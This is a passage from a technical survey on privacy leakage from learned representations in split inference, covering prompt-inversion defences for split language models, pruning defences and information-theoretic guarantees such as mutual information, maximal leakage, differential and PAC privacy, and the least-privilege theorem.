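Wu and colleagues summarise the result as a drop in gender accuracy from 92.6% to 55.5%. But an encoder with no privacy training already lowers accuracy to 77.8%, so the defence accounts for 22 of those 37 points. The transcript penalty accounts for at most 6 points, which is a third of the spread between splits.

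The data come from only 118 speakers, so each split tests the attacker on about 24 people. The spread over five splits is 16.9 points, which gives a rough 95% interval of 35% to 76% for gender accuracy. The new attacker probably did worse than it would have against the ordinary encoder, but the experiment is too small to show that its accuracy fell to chance.

### Prompts sent to a shared language model

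*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) considers a phone that runs the first four layers of a language model and sends the resulting vectors, one per token, to a cloud server that tries to recover the prompt. Running more layers on the phone gives little protection. Without a defence, a newly trained classifier recovered 84.7% of the tokens in medical prompts after four layers and 81.1% after sixteen.

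They first ruled out a popular design, in which a small add-on module called an adapter computes a correction and adds it to the vector. If the correction is deterministic and changes slowly enough, the addition can be reversed, so no information is lost. The experiment was consistent with this theorem. The adversary used in training fell to about 50% accuracy, but a new attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens from the same vectors.

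Their own adapters replace the vector instead of correcting it. Each adapter compresses the 4,096 coordinates to r numbers and expands them again, without adding noise. A classifier learns to identify each token from its vector, while the adapters learn to make it fail and to keep the model's predictions good. A trained classifier's score gives only a lower bound on mutual information, although Noorbakhsh and colleagues describe this training as minimising an upper bound.

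The table gives token recovery for Llama-2-7B with r = 256. The weight λ sets how much privacy is prioritized over prediction. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Prompts | λ | Adversary from training | New classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | no defence | – | 92.4% | 33.7 |
| | 0.5 | 50.8% | 63.4% | 90.1 |
| | 0.9 | 36.1% | 38.9% | 95.9 |
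| Medical | no defence | – | 88.7% | 25.9 |
| | 0.5 | 51.0% | 53.7% | 60.1 |
| | 0.9 | 12.5% | 34.8% | 82.6 |
| Legal | no defence | – | 96.7% | 7.8 |
| | 0.5 | 51.2% | 53.8% | 11.9 |
| | 0.9 | 32.0% | 34.5% | 30.9 |

The defence does protect against these attackers. At λ = 0.5, a new classifier recovered 29 to 43 points less than it did without a defence. Noorbakhsh and colleagues say that new attackers closely track the training adversary. This is often true, but on medical prompts at λ = 0.9, the new classifier recovered almost three times as many tokens as the training adversary. A third attack, which searches for a prompt that would produce the observed vectors, did slightly worse than the training adversary in every test with the defence.

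In their comparison with other methods, Noorbakhsh and colleagues list recovery rates of 50.8%, 51.0% and 51.2% for their adapters under a heading that attributes the results to the new classifier, but those scores come from the training adversary. With the new classifier's score of 63.4%, the adapters' advantage over Laplace noise on airline reviews is only 1.5 points, since the noise held recovery to 64.9%, and the noise also had a lower perplexity, at 75.2. On legal prompts the adapters remain far ahead of the noise, with 53.8% recovery against 85.8% and a lower perplexity. The noise figures are uncertain, because an appendix gives 82.4% recovery and a perplexity of 25.5 for the same noise setting on airline reviews.

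Noorbakhsh and colleagues also report that the adapters mainly protect sensitive words, with an attacker at λ = 0.9 recovering 54% to 58% of sensitive tokens and 88% to 99% of common ones. In the main results for that model, however, every attacker recovers less than 50% of all tokens. The overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both groups, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same runs. The definition of recovery is also strict. In one example, the attacker turned "Gangrene" into "gangrene", and the word still counted as protected.

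### A bound of 2,304 bits on a 15-bit token

Noorbakhsh and colleagues support the design with a bound on the leakage about each token:

I(token; Z) ≤ r · log₂(2B/ε)

The bound comes from counting the values that the r numbers can take if each lies between −B and B and the computer stores it to precision ε. The paper tests r = 256, 512 and 1,024 but doesn't give B or ε. With B = 1 and ε = 1/256, each number can hold log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the bound for the smallest adapter is 256 · 9 = 2,304 bits. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a token holds at most log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits.

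No realistic choice of B and ε rescues the bound. Even if each number could take only two values, 256 of them could hold 256 bits. At 9 bits each, the bound says something about a token only if r is 1. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also insert it into a limit on the chance of recovering a whole prompt of n tokens:

(n · r · log₂(2B/ε) + 1) / (n · log₂ 32,000)

For their 32-token prompts, this limits the probability to at most 154.

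The bound is an upper limit, so its failure doesn't prove that the adapters leak everything. But the argument that they must lose information is also incomplete, because prompts of limited length produce only finitely many vectors, and even a narrow layer can map each one to a different output. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) goes further and calls inversion "logically impossible" for a noiseless encoder that compresses its input, but the same objection applies.

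Noorbakhsh and colleagues also state that the leakage about a whole prompt can't exceed the sum of the leakages about its tokens. The xor of two independent random bits is a counterexample, because it reveals nothing about either bit alone but does reveal whether they match. They acknowledge that their training objective covers only attackers who work on one position at a time, and they leave attackers who read the whole sequence to future work.

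### CutClean: pruning instead of noise

Magliolo and colleagues first train an image classifier with their penalty on what linear adversaries can predict, using one adversary per block of the network. CutClean then deletes the channels with the smallest weights, a choice that does not depend on the private attribute, and trains the network for ten more epochs. They try several levels of deletion and, for a binary attribute, keep the network with the best task accuracy among those whose last adversary is right at most 65% of the time.

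| Task and data | Adversary, ordinary network | Adversary, CutClean | Task accuracy, before and after | Channels deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, faces | 87.6% | 62.7% | 91.8%, 90.3% | 60% |
| Heavy make-up, faces | 80.3% | 64.4% | 77.7%, 73.1% | 30% |
| Bird type, private background | 89.0% | 64.6% | 88.8%, 86.6% | 20% |
| Object type, private image corruption | 62.9% | 13.3% | 84.2%, 81.4% | 10% |

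Chance accuracy is 50% in the first three rows and 10% in the last. Pruning seems to contribute little to privacy. In the blond-hair experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 51.1% on validation data with the information penalty alone, and 62.7% on test data after pruning. This can happen because the selection rule accepts any network that keeps the adversary below 65%, then chooses among those by task accuracy alone. Deleting channels from a finished vector can't add information about A, but the extra training afterwards can. Magliolo and colleagues saw the adversary's accuracy recover at some higher levels of deletion.

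All these scores come from linear adversaries trained alongside the network. The experiment did not include freezing the pruned network and training a nonlinear classifier on its output, the test that revealed the remaining leakage in earlier work on adversarial removal.

### Which gains survive a new attacker

The defences tested against a newly trained attacker kept part of their advantage. Adaptive noise reduced digit recognition to 48%, and the prompt adapters reduced token recovery to between 54% and 63% at the middle setting. InfoShield's gain probably holds too, though the margin of error is wide with 118 speakers. InfoDecom's result depends on one inversion network, CutClean's on a linear adversary from training, and Shredder's headline figure on an estimator.

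A stronger attack can greatly change such results. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, cite an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which attacks adapted to the defence extracted 1.16 to 6.59 times as much from face images. Politis and Pappas re-examined their own company's attempts to train language models split between a device and a server. They counted an attack as valid only if it detected a known leak in an undefended system and found nothing in shuffled data.

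In one round of 19 designs, only 4 of the 24 planned attacks passed that check, but those four found leaks in 13 of the designs. A later round tested seven designs that added noise to the transmitted vectors or rounded them coarsely, and the attacks succeeded against all of them. The attacks predicted the share of punctuation in the text with a correlation 0.79 to 0.89 above the baseline. The researchers had set a limit of 0.02.

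Some of the company's reassuring results came from flawed tests. One evaluation matched each vector with the next token instead of the token it encoded, so it couldn't measure how well the current token was hidden. Another covered only the vectors the device sent first and found little leakage. But the server also receives gradients, the signals used to update the model during training, and an attacker who used both the vectors and the gradients broke the privacy limit. The device had also mixed fake rows into its data, and the gradients revealed exactly which rows were real. Clipping the gradients and adding Gaussian noise removed that leak and raised prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, but nobody tested stronger reconstruction attacks against the noisy version.

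Most of these scores also combine leakage from the label with any further leakage from the representation. The digit test is an exception, because an attacker with the label alone would be right about 20% of the time. CutClean is another, because Magliolo and colleagues balanced their data so that the label carries no information about the private attribute. Everything their adversary gains over chance is therefore excess leakage, including the 12.7 points that remain in the blond-hair experiment.

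## What a small mutual information means for an attacker's success

Experiments measure leakage in percentage points of attacker accuracy, whereas certificates measure it in bits. Two inequalities convert one into the other.

### From bits to guesses

Suppose A has k possible values, and the attacker computes a guess from Z that is wrong with probability e. Someone who has the guess can learn A in two steps. They first find out whether the guess is right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it is wrong, they find out which of the other k − 1 values is correct, which takes at most log₂(k − 1) bits. The guess can't contain more information about A than Z does, so

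H(A|Z) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(k − 1)

By Fano's inequality, h(e) + e log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(A|Z), where e is the probability that an attacker guesses the attribute A incorrectly from the representation Z, h is the binary entropy function in bits, and k is the number of values A can take. Since H(A|Z) = H(A) − I(A;Z), an upper limit on the leakage I(A;Z) gives a lower limit on the attacker's error. For a balanced binary attribute, H(A) is 1 bit and the term with k is zero, so h(e) ≥ 1 − I(A;Z). If the leakage is 0.01 bits, the attacker is wrong at least 44.1% of the time and right at most 55.9% of the time.

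A second inequality limits the attacker gain directly. Let p₁ be the attacker's success rate with Z and p₀ the best possible rate without it. If someone shuffles the vectors so that each person gets a stranger's, the attack succeeds at most p₀ of the time. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true pairs of A and Z and the shuffled pairs. By data processing, the single fact of whether the guess was right can't separate the two cases better than the full pairs do. Therefore

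D(p₁‖p₀) ≤ I(A;Z)

Xiao and Devadas prove this for any definition of a successful attack in *PAC Privacy*. If all k values are equally likely, it is the same as Fano's inequality. Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but weaker version:

p₁ − p₀ ≤ √(I(A;Z)·ln 2 / 2)

With 0.01 bits of mutual information, the attacker's gain is again limited to 5.9 percentage points. An attacker can reach this limit if, for example, Z is a copy of A that the defender flips 44.1% of the time.

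The same argument works separately for the people with each label. Averaging the results gives

p₁ − p₀ ≤ √(I(A;Z|Y)·ln 2 / 2)

where p₀ is now the success rate of the best guess from the label alone.

Because of the square root, the defender has to reduce the leakage a hundredfold to reduce the bound on the attacker's gain tenfold. Limiting the gain to one percentage point requires reducing the leakage to about 0.0003 bits. The certificate described earlier, with a measured value of 0.4 bits and an error of 0.54 bits, is therefore nearly useless for a binary attribute that is balanced within each class. It guarantees an excess of at most 0.94 bits, which still allows an attacker to be right 99.3% of the time.

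The increase in success that Pinsker's version allows does not depend on p₀, which makes the bound loose for secrets that are hard to guess. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* considers a total leakage of about 0.00023 nats, which can raise a 50% chance of success to at most 51.08%, and a 0.78% chance (1 in 128) to at most 0.98%. Pinsker's version gives a limit of 1.86% in the second case. These conversions are easy to get wrong. *SIMD-PAC-DB* correctly converts a quarter of a nat into a success rate of at most 84% for a balanced secret, but its figure of 53% for 1/128 of a nat should be about 56%.

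### The same bits can be harmless or ruinous

In the noisy running example, where the defender releases the label and a copy of A flipped 25% of the time, the excess leakage is 0.143 bits. An attacker with the label alone guesses A correctly 75% of the time. The noisy copy agrees with the label for 62.5% of people, and the attacker is right about 90% of them. For the other 37.5%, the label and the copy conflict and are equally reliable, so the attacker is right half the time. The overall success rate is 0.625·0.9 + 0.375·0.5 = 75%, so adding the noisy copy does not raise it.

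The last column of this table uses the sharper inequality, D(p₁‖p₀) ≤ I(A;Z|Y).

| Chance of a flip | Excess leakage, bits | Attacker's success | Actual gain, points | Largest gain the bound allows, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.811 | 100% | 25 | 25 |
| 11% | 0.387 | 89% | 14 | 25 |
| 25% | 0.143 | 75% | 0 | 17 |
| 40% | 0.022 | 75% | 0 | 7 |

Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation Efficiency Under Privacy Constraints*, show that, in general, a noisy copy of a bit doesn't improve the best guess when the flip probability is at least 1 − p, where p is the probability of the bit's likelier value. In the running example, 25% is exactly that threshold. They also prove that if a secret's values are all equally likely, zero gain means that Z and the secret are independent.

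The 0.143 bits can still be harmful despite the zero gain. An attacker who can choose whom to target, such as a blackmailer or an insurer, can limit their targets to people for whom the two clues agree and be right 90% of the time.

The opposite error, assuming that a small leakage protects everyone, is more serious. Suppose each person has a 20-bit secret, with about a million equally likely values. Z is the secret itself for a random 1% of people and blank for everyone else. The leakage is only 0.01·20 = 0.2 bits, but in a population of a million, the attacker learns the full secrets of about 10,000 people and knows who they are. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) calls this kind of mechanism "name-and-shame" and gives the general formula, in which the leakage is the probability of disclosure times the entropy of the secret.

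A different mechanism also leaks 0.2 bits by releasing one bit of each person's secret, flipped 24.3% of the time. The attacker's chance of guessing a person's whole secret is then about 1.4 in a million, compared with 1 in 100 under name-and-shame.

A mechanism that leaks more mutual information can give an attacker a lower chance of guessing the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) cites an example by Smith with a 64-bit key. One mechanism reveals the whole key if it is a multiple of eight and almost nothing otherwise. It leaks 8.17 bits, and the attacker can guess the key at least one time in eight. A second mechanism always reveals the first nine bits, so it leaks 9 bits, but the attacker's chance of guessing the whole key is only 1 in 2⁵⁵.

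### Limits for the worst attribute and the worst input

Issa and colleagues propose a measure called maximal leakage, which they define in terms of guessing. Let U be any discrete attribute that depends on Z only through the input X, possibly with some randomness. Compare the best chance of guessing U with Z to the best chance without it. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest ratio that any U can produce:

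L(X→Z) = max over U of log₂ (P(correct guess of U with Z) / P(correct guess of U without Z))

The maximum covers infinitely many attributes, but for discrete variables it has a short formula:

L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_x p(z|x)

The name-and-shame mechanism has a maximal leakage of log₂(2²⁰·0.01 + 0.99), or 13.4 bits, while the mechanism that releases one noisy bit has a maximal leakage of 0.6 bits. Both have a mutual information of 0.2 bits.

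Maximal leakage also accounts for leakage that is hidden in the noisy running example. Among people with the same label, suppose that the more common value of A comes in three equally frequent subtypes. Together with the rarer value, they make four equally likely possibilities, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time, and a guess using the noisy bit is right 37.5% of the time. The maximal leakage of that bit is log₂ 1.5, which means it can multiply an attacker's success rate by at most 1.5, and this four-valued attribute reaches that limit.

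Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. It doesn't change if the attacker chooses the target after seeing Z or makes several guesses. It depends on which inputs are possible but not on how common they are. But it still averages over outputs, and Issa and colleagues accept disclosures that are rare enough. If the name-and-shame mechanism exposed one person in a million instead of one in a hundred, its maximal leakage would be about 1 bit. Stadler and colleagues' impossibility theorem uses a version that conditions on the label.

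Local differential privacy makes no exception for rare outputs. It requires, for every output z and every pair of inputs x and x′,

p(z|x) ≤ e^ε·p(z|x′)

Seeing Z can then change the odds between any two inputs by at most a factor of e^ε. For a bit flipped 25% of the time, e^ε = 3. The name-and-shame mechanism has no finite ε, because an output that names one secret cannot occur when the secret is different. A relaxed version applies the inequality to sets of outputs and adds a small probability δ to its right side. Name-and-shame satisfies this version only if δ is at least the chance of disclosure, which is 1% here.

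Such a strict guarantee also limits the useful information. If the input determines a balanced binary label, nobody can predict the label from Z with accuracy above e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An accuracy of 99% requires an ε of at least 4.6, which also allows the odds of a private attribute to change by a factor of 99. Deng and colleagues similarly reject ordinary differential privacy for split inference because it makes any two inputs hard to distinguish.

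### Differential privacy is also a bound on mutual information

The usual form of differential privacy protects a database. Its inequality compares databases that differ in one person's record. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, show that this is closer to an information bound than it looks. Write Xᵢ for one person's record, X₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Z for the published output. Their condition is

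I(Xᵢ;Z|X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε nats

for every person i and every possible distribution of the database. Differential privacy with parameter ε implies this condition, with the smaller of ε and ε² on the right. In the other direction, the condition implies the relaxed version of differential privacy, with parameters that shrink to zero as ε does. If either the records or the outputs have a bounded number of possible values, the condition and the relaxed version are equivalent.

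Differential privacy therefore gets its strength from conditioning on everyone else's data and taking the worst-case distribution instead of the actual one, not from avoiding mutual information. When a device releases a representation of one person, there is no one else to condition on, so Cuff and Yu's measure is the largest value that I(X;Z) can take in any population.

Even bounding that worst case allows rare disclosures. The name-and-shame mechanism leaks at most 0.2 bits in every population with 20-bit secrets, so it meets the condition with ε = 0.14. This is consistent with the theorem because the δ in the relaxed version allows rare disclosures.

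Lu and Sridharan (2026), in *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy*, find that converting a mutual-information bound into a δ is uninformative in practice. The conversion uses the Pinsker bound again, so ε nats give a δ of √(2ε). This reaches 1 when ε is 0.5, and a δ of 1 guarantees nothing. The exact inequality is slightly tighter, but at 0.5 nats it still allows an attacker to tell two candidate records apart about 95% of the time. The conversion is useless for large budgets, as they say, and guaranteeing a δ of 0.01 with it requires a budget of 0.00005 nats.

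Conditioning on everyone else's records can also hide leakage when records are related. Suppose a thousand villagers drink from one well, so either all or none are infected. A count of infections with enough noise to hide one person's record will still be near 0 or near 1,000, which reveals everyone's status. Anyone who knows 999 of the records learns nothing new from the count, so I(Xᵢ;Z|X₋ᵢ) is zero, although I(Xᵢ;Z) can be close to a full bit. Cuff and Yu warn about this weakness for correlated data such as social networks.

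### PAC privacy

Xiao and Devadas call a mechanism PAC private if no attacker, however powerful, can meet a chosen criterion with more than a chosen probability. The criterion might be recovering a record exactly or deciding whether someone's record was in the training data (membership inference). They assume the attacker knows the mechanism and the distribution of the data. The defender adds noise to cap the mutual information, as described earlier, and uses D(p₁‖p₀) to convert that cap from nats into a bound on the attacker's success rate.

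The same bound on mutual information limits an attacker's success under every criterion, but the limit depends on the criterion. Suppose a dataset contains records drawn independently from 100 equally likely values. If 1 nat leaks about the whole dataset, the general bound limits an attacker's chance of identifying a given record to 36%, compared with 1% by guessing. If the mechanism treats all records alike, the leakage about each one is at most 1 nat divided by the number of records, and the limit falls to 17% for 10 records and 6% for 50.

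In most applications the secret is which records the defender used for training. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* builds 128 overlapping subsets of a pool of data, with each record in exactly half of them, and picks one subset at random, so every record has a 50% prior chance of being included. Because the defender creates this distribution, nobody has to estimate it, which removes a serious weakness of average-case guarantees. By contrast, a hospital that releases a patient's embedding can't choose the population the patient comes from.

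The guarantee covers only the choice of subset. The definition assumes that the attacker already knows the whole pool of records, so it doesn't protect the text of a record. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* planted a test string in a language model's training data. The system still printed the string at a budget where attackers gained no measurable advantage in deciding whether the chosen subset contained it. The string appeared equally often whether or not the chosen model had memorised it.

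*Residual-PAC Privacy* measures the uncertainty that remains after a release instead of the information lost, and optimises the shape of the noise. In classification tests, it put most of the noise in directions that don't affect the predicted class. The measure is still an average, and the paper acknowledges that a mutual-information budget alone doesn't rule out rare, severe disclosures.

### Fisher information and reconstruction

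Fisher-information bounds concern how accurately an attacker can rebuild the input. For a network with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the Fisher information matrix is

F = JᵀJ/σ²

where J again describes how strongly each output responds to each input value. The Cramér–Rao bound states that an unbiased estimate of the input has a covariance of at least F⁻¹. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero for every possible input. Maeng and colleagues use the average Fisher information per input value as a privacy measure, which they call dFIL. The attacker's mean squared error per value is then at least 1/dFIL.

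This bound applies to each input separately and needs no distribution over inputs, but it assumes that the attacker is unbiased. An attacker who knows that pixels lie between −1 and 1 can always answer 0 and have a squared error of at most 1, even when dFIL is 0.01 and the bound is 100. Networks trained to rebuild images are also biased, because they fill in what faces usually look like.

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* converts the matrix into an entropy, which gives the measure FSInfo. Rearranging its formulas gives a lower limit of e^(−2·FSInfo)/(2πe) on the error per input value. At an FSInfo of −2, the strictest setting mentioned earlier for InfoDecom's face experiment, the limit is 3.2, which is again higher than the error of an attacker who always answers 0 for values between −1 and 1. The paper assumes unbiased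 attackers for simplicity and points to a technique by Maeng and colleagues for biased ones. It derives a second limit from Fano's inequality, which requires the mutual information but not the assumption of unbiased attackers.

A private attribute can also be fully exposed even when the reconstruction error is large. Suppose the attribute makes each of 10,000 pixels brighter by 0.1, and the device adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel. A single pixel reveals little, but averaging all of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so the attribute is obvious if nothing else affects the overall brightness.

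| Guarantee | What it limits | Who is protected | What the defender has to know or assume | Name-and-shame, 1% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Information about A | The population on average | The distribution of the data | 0.2 bits |
| Maximal leakage | Gain in guessing any attribute | An average over outputs | Which inputs are possible | 13.4 bits |
| Local differential privacy | Change in the odds between any two inputs | Every person, for every output | Nothing about the population | No finite ε |
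| PAC privacy | Success at any chosen attack | An average over the draw of the secret | How the secret was drawn | 0.2 bits |
| Fisher information | Accuracy of reconstruction | Each input separately | An unbiased attacker and a smooth model | Not defined for discrete secrets |

### What a limit on I(A;Z) leaves out

The most obvious gap is that a bound on leakage about one attribute doesn't limit leakage about others. If Z is a person's illness, and illness is independent of race, then Z leaks no information about race. A defender who has named only race as sensitive would therefore release everyone's diagnosis.

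The attacker may also know something that the calculation doesn't include. In an example from Lu and Sridharan, a survey of 1,000 people finds 300 smokers and the smoking rate is published. An attacker has stolen 500 of the records, which contain 50 smokers. From the published rate, the attacker can work out that half of the remaining people smoke, although the stolen records suggested one in ten. If the stolen records had been a random sample, they would have contained about 150 smokers and the published rate would have revealed little. Lu and Sridharan therefore measure how much a release improves predictions about the remaining people, given the records already stolen. They prove that neither a bound on this measure nor differential privacy implies the other.

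When the defender can specify what the attacker knows, they can correct for it by conditioning on it. *PAC Privacy* does this by replacing both the mutual information and the prior success rate with their conditional versions. *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) studies a generalisation of differential privacy in which the designer specifies the secrets. It expresses this form of privacy as the mutual information between the output and the secret, given the public information. The excess leakage I(A;Z|Y) has the same form, with the label Y as the public information.

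A shift in the population can change the leakage even if the model stays the same. Suppose Z reveals exactly whether a patient has a condition. If one person in a hundred has it, the leakage is only 0.081 bits. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have it, the same Z leaks 1 bit. The maximal leakage is 1 bit in both populations.

Leakage also accumulates over repeated releases. Suppose an attacker has a hundred noisy copies of a balanced binary attribute. If each copy leaks 0.01 bits and the errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 88% of the time.

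### The case for averages

Defenders of average-case guarantees reply that worst-case guarantees reduce accuracy so much that engineers weaken them until they offer little protection. Lu and Sridharan cite deployments of differential privacy with an ε as high as 20, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 485 million. A modest average-case guarantee that engineers enforce may protect people better.

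The measured gains in utility over differential privacy are large. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* reports 87.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 while limiting the success rate of membership inference to 51.08% after a million queries. Differential privacy gives the same limit at an ε of 0.04. For text, *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* compared its method with PMixED, a method with a standard differential-privacy guarantee, at equal limits on membership inference. For outputs of 100 to a million tokens, the PAC-private system kept 98% of the improvement that private data can provide. PMixED kept at most 56%, and only 1% to 3% at a million tokens.

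These comparisons match the two guarantees against a single attack, with a prior that the defender controls. Differential privacy also covers populations and attackers that the PAC calculation leaves out, so PAC needs less noise partly because its guarantee is narrower. *Residual-PAC Privacy* makes a similar comparison for estimated averages on two small datasets. Its method needed less noise than differential privacy there, but it concludes that neither framework dominates.

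The reply is convincing for membership in a training set, where the defender supplies the randomness and every record has the same chance of being included. It is much weaker for representations of individual people, because a patient with an unusual scan is not protected by the fact that most other scans reveal little.

A defender can protect such patients by limiting how far each person's signal may lie from one of a few fixed class centres. If the largest allowed distance is r and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noisy signal gives someone who already knows the centre at most r²/(2σ²) nats of further information, in any population. By Pinsker's inequality, an attacker then gains at most r/(2σ) over guessing from the centre alone, for every attribute. Setting σ to 50r limits the gain to one percentage point, and the label can still be read if the centres are far enough apart. But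 choosing the right centre amounts to predicting the label, so the user's device would have to do nearly all the computation that model partitioning was meant to move to the server.

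## Whether a useful representation can leak nothing beyond its label

Advocates of model partitioning hope to send the server a representation that is richer than the label but still contains only what the task needs. Stadler and colleagues trace this hope to the principle of least privilege in computer security, which holds that a program should have only the access its job requires. They formalized the principle and proved that, under one assumption about the labels, a representation's leakage must be at least as great as its usefulness.

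### The least-privilege theorem

Suppose an attacker who has the label Y makes the best possible guess about an attribute A, then sees the representation Z and guesses again. Z satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute A,

P(correct guess of A from Y and Z) ≤ 2^γ · P(correct guess of A from Y alone)

The attribute A can depend on the input X, the label and chance, as long as Z has no other connection to it. The smallest γ that works is the maximal leakage from the previous section, conditioned on the label. Without the conditioning, the definition would fail trivially, because any Z that predicts the label also predicts a different attribute that matches the label for all but a handful of people.

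The theorem assumes that every label has a positive probability for every input, so even a photograph of a broad grin has some chance of the label "not smiling". Stadler and colleagues consider this realistic where labels are noisy or subjective, as in emotion recognition. Under this assumption,

γ ≥ I(Y;Z)

If Z contains 0.9 bits of information about the label, then seeing Z multiplies an attacker's success rate at guessing some attribute by at least 2^0.9, or about 1.87. The theorem also holds if utility is the logarithm of the ratio between the accuracy of predicting the label from Z and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

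The proof is short. For discrete variables, the smallest γ is

γ = log₂ max_y Σ_z max_x p(z|x)

where the inner maximum covers only the inputs that can occur with label y. If every input can occur with every label, then learning the label rules out no inputs. The label drops out of the formula, which leaves the ordinary maximal leakage from X to Z. Maximal leakage is never smaller than I(X;Z), and by data processing I(X;Z) is never smaller than I(Y;Z).

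Because the formula takes the largest value over all labels, the proof also works under the weaker assumption that one label, such as "healthy", could occur with every input.

Under the original assumption, γ can be zero only if Z is independent of the input and therefore useless. But if the input determines the label, the encoder can compute Y and release it, which gives γ = 0 and full utility.

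### When 1% of the labels are wrong

Real labels often lie between these two cases, since the input nearly determines them but some are wrong. Suppose each input belongs to one of two equally common classes, and the recorded label Y is the true class flipped 1% of the time. Let Z be the true class. Z contains 1 − h(0.01) = 0.919 bits about the label and reveals I(X;Z|Y) = h(0.01) = 0.081 bits about the input beyond the label. But both classes can occur with either label, so γ is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

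That full bit comes from an odd attribute, which is 0 for everyone whose label is wrong and a random whole number from 1 to 99 for everyone else. All 100 values are equally likely whatever the label, so an attacker who sees only the label guesses correctly 1% of the time. An attacker who also sees the true class knows whose label is wrong, and so guesses correctly for all of those people and for one in 99 of the others, or 2% of everyone. Z therefore doubles the success rate but raises it by only one percentage point.

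No attribute gives a larger gain in percentage points. For people whose label is right, the attacker learns nothing new from Z and could make the same guesses without it. Only the 1% of people with wrong labels can add to the gain.

| Wrong labels | Utility I(Y;Z) | Excess I(X;Z\|Y) | Smallest γ | Largest gain for any attribute, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.919 | 0.081 | 1 | 1 |
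| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.011 | 1 | 0.1 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the labels improve, the excess in bits falls smoothly towards zero. The smallest γ stays at 1 bit until every label is correct, then drops to zero, because it depends on which inputs are possible with a given label, not on how likely they are.

Mutual information has a trade-off of its own, but a much milder one. A strong data processing inequality for the step from input to label gives I(Y;Z) ≤ η·I(X;Z), and η is 0.98², or about 0.96, when 1% of labels are wrong. Combining this with Fischer's identity, I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z), gives

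I(X;Z|Y) ≥ (1/η − 1)·I(Y;Z) ≈ 0.041·I(Y;Z)

A useful Z must therefore reveal something about the input beyond the label, but the inequality only requires this extra information to be at least about 4% of the information Z holds about the label. High utility is compatible with small excess Shannon leakage. The theorem doesn't contradict this because it concerns the worst attribute under a stricter measure.

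The odd attribute also depends on whether the label is wrong, which nobody can tell from the input. The definition allows this because A can depend on Y as well as X. If A could depend only on the input and chance, Z would multiply the attacker's success rate by at most 1/0.99 in this example, because an attacker without Z can treat the label as the true class and be right at least 99% as often as one with Z. The leakage would then be 0.0145 bits, far below the utility of 0.919 bits, so the theorem fails for such attributes.

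This matters because the usual worry is about such attributes, like race in a photograph. But attributes tied to label errors can also be sensitive. If Y is what patients told an insurer about smoking and Z is their true smoking status read from a scan, an insurer with both knows who lied.

### Objections to the theorem

Stadler and colleagues anticipate the objection that their definition covers too many attributes. They suggest that future work could restrict it to attributes an attacker can identify efficiently, but reply that this restriction would abandon the original promise to leak the intended task and "nothing else". They add that γ is already a lenient measure, because it averages over the population instead of protecting each person.

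The reply works against a literal version of that promise, but it is less convincing against the claim that the excess is merely small. A guarantee that no attribute gains more than one percentage point may be good enough in practice, even when γ is 1 bit.

Stadler and colleagues leave open whether a better trade-off exists without the assumption that every label is possible for every input. A small example shows that one does. Take ten equally common classes that form five pairs of look-alikes, such as wolves and huskies, and suppose that 1% of labels name the other member of the pair. If Z is the true class, its utility is 3.32 − 0.08 = 3.24 bits. Each label is compatible with only two classes, so γ is 1 bit. The trade-off therefore depends on which classes the labellers could confuse. The assumption may not hold in practice, since people who label photographs may mistake a wolf for a husky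 but are unlikely to mistake it for a lorry.

### The comparison with local differential privacy

Earlier researchers hoped that least-privilege learning would protect people with less loss of utility than differential privacy. Stadler and colleagues show that local differential privacy implies the least-privilege principle. If observing Z can change the odds between any two inputs by at most a factor of 2^ε, then Z satisfies the principle with γ = ε. They conclude that least-privilege learning can't provide an alternative that loses less utility.

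That conclusion doesn't follow, because the implication holds in only one direction. In the example with 1% wrong labels, releasing the true class gives γ = 1 bit and a utility of 0.919 bits. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 allows the odds to change by at most a factor of two. Under that limit, the best encoder flips the true class a third of the time, which leaves about 0.08 bits of information about the label. With both parameters set to 1, the least-privilege principle therefore allows more than ten times the utility. It allows more utility because its privacy guarantee is weaker. Releasing the true class exposes everyone whose label is wrong, which local differential privacy would prevent.

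### Twelve attributes of a face

Stadler and colleagues also tested ordinary attributes on LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no annotations. They chose 12 partly subjective attributes to make the assumption about the labels plausible. They trained a convolutional network to predict one attribute, used its last layer's output as Z, and measured how well an attacker could infer each of the others from Z. They repeated every experiment five times.

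Two versions of the attacker used a separate fifth of the photographs. One guessed the private attribute from the task label alone, using the frequencies in those photographs. The other trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on both the label and the representation. The logarithm of the ratio between their success rates estimates how much the representation reveals about that attribute beyond the label.

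For every task, at least one attribute had a gain larger than the network's utility. A network trained to detect smiling helped the attacker infer whether a person was white, one trained to recognise oval faces revealed a lot about gender, and one trained to detect heavy make-up revealed pale skin and attractiveness.

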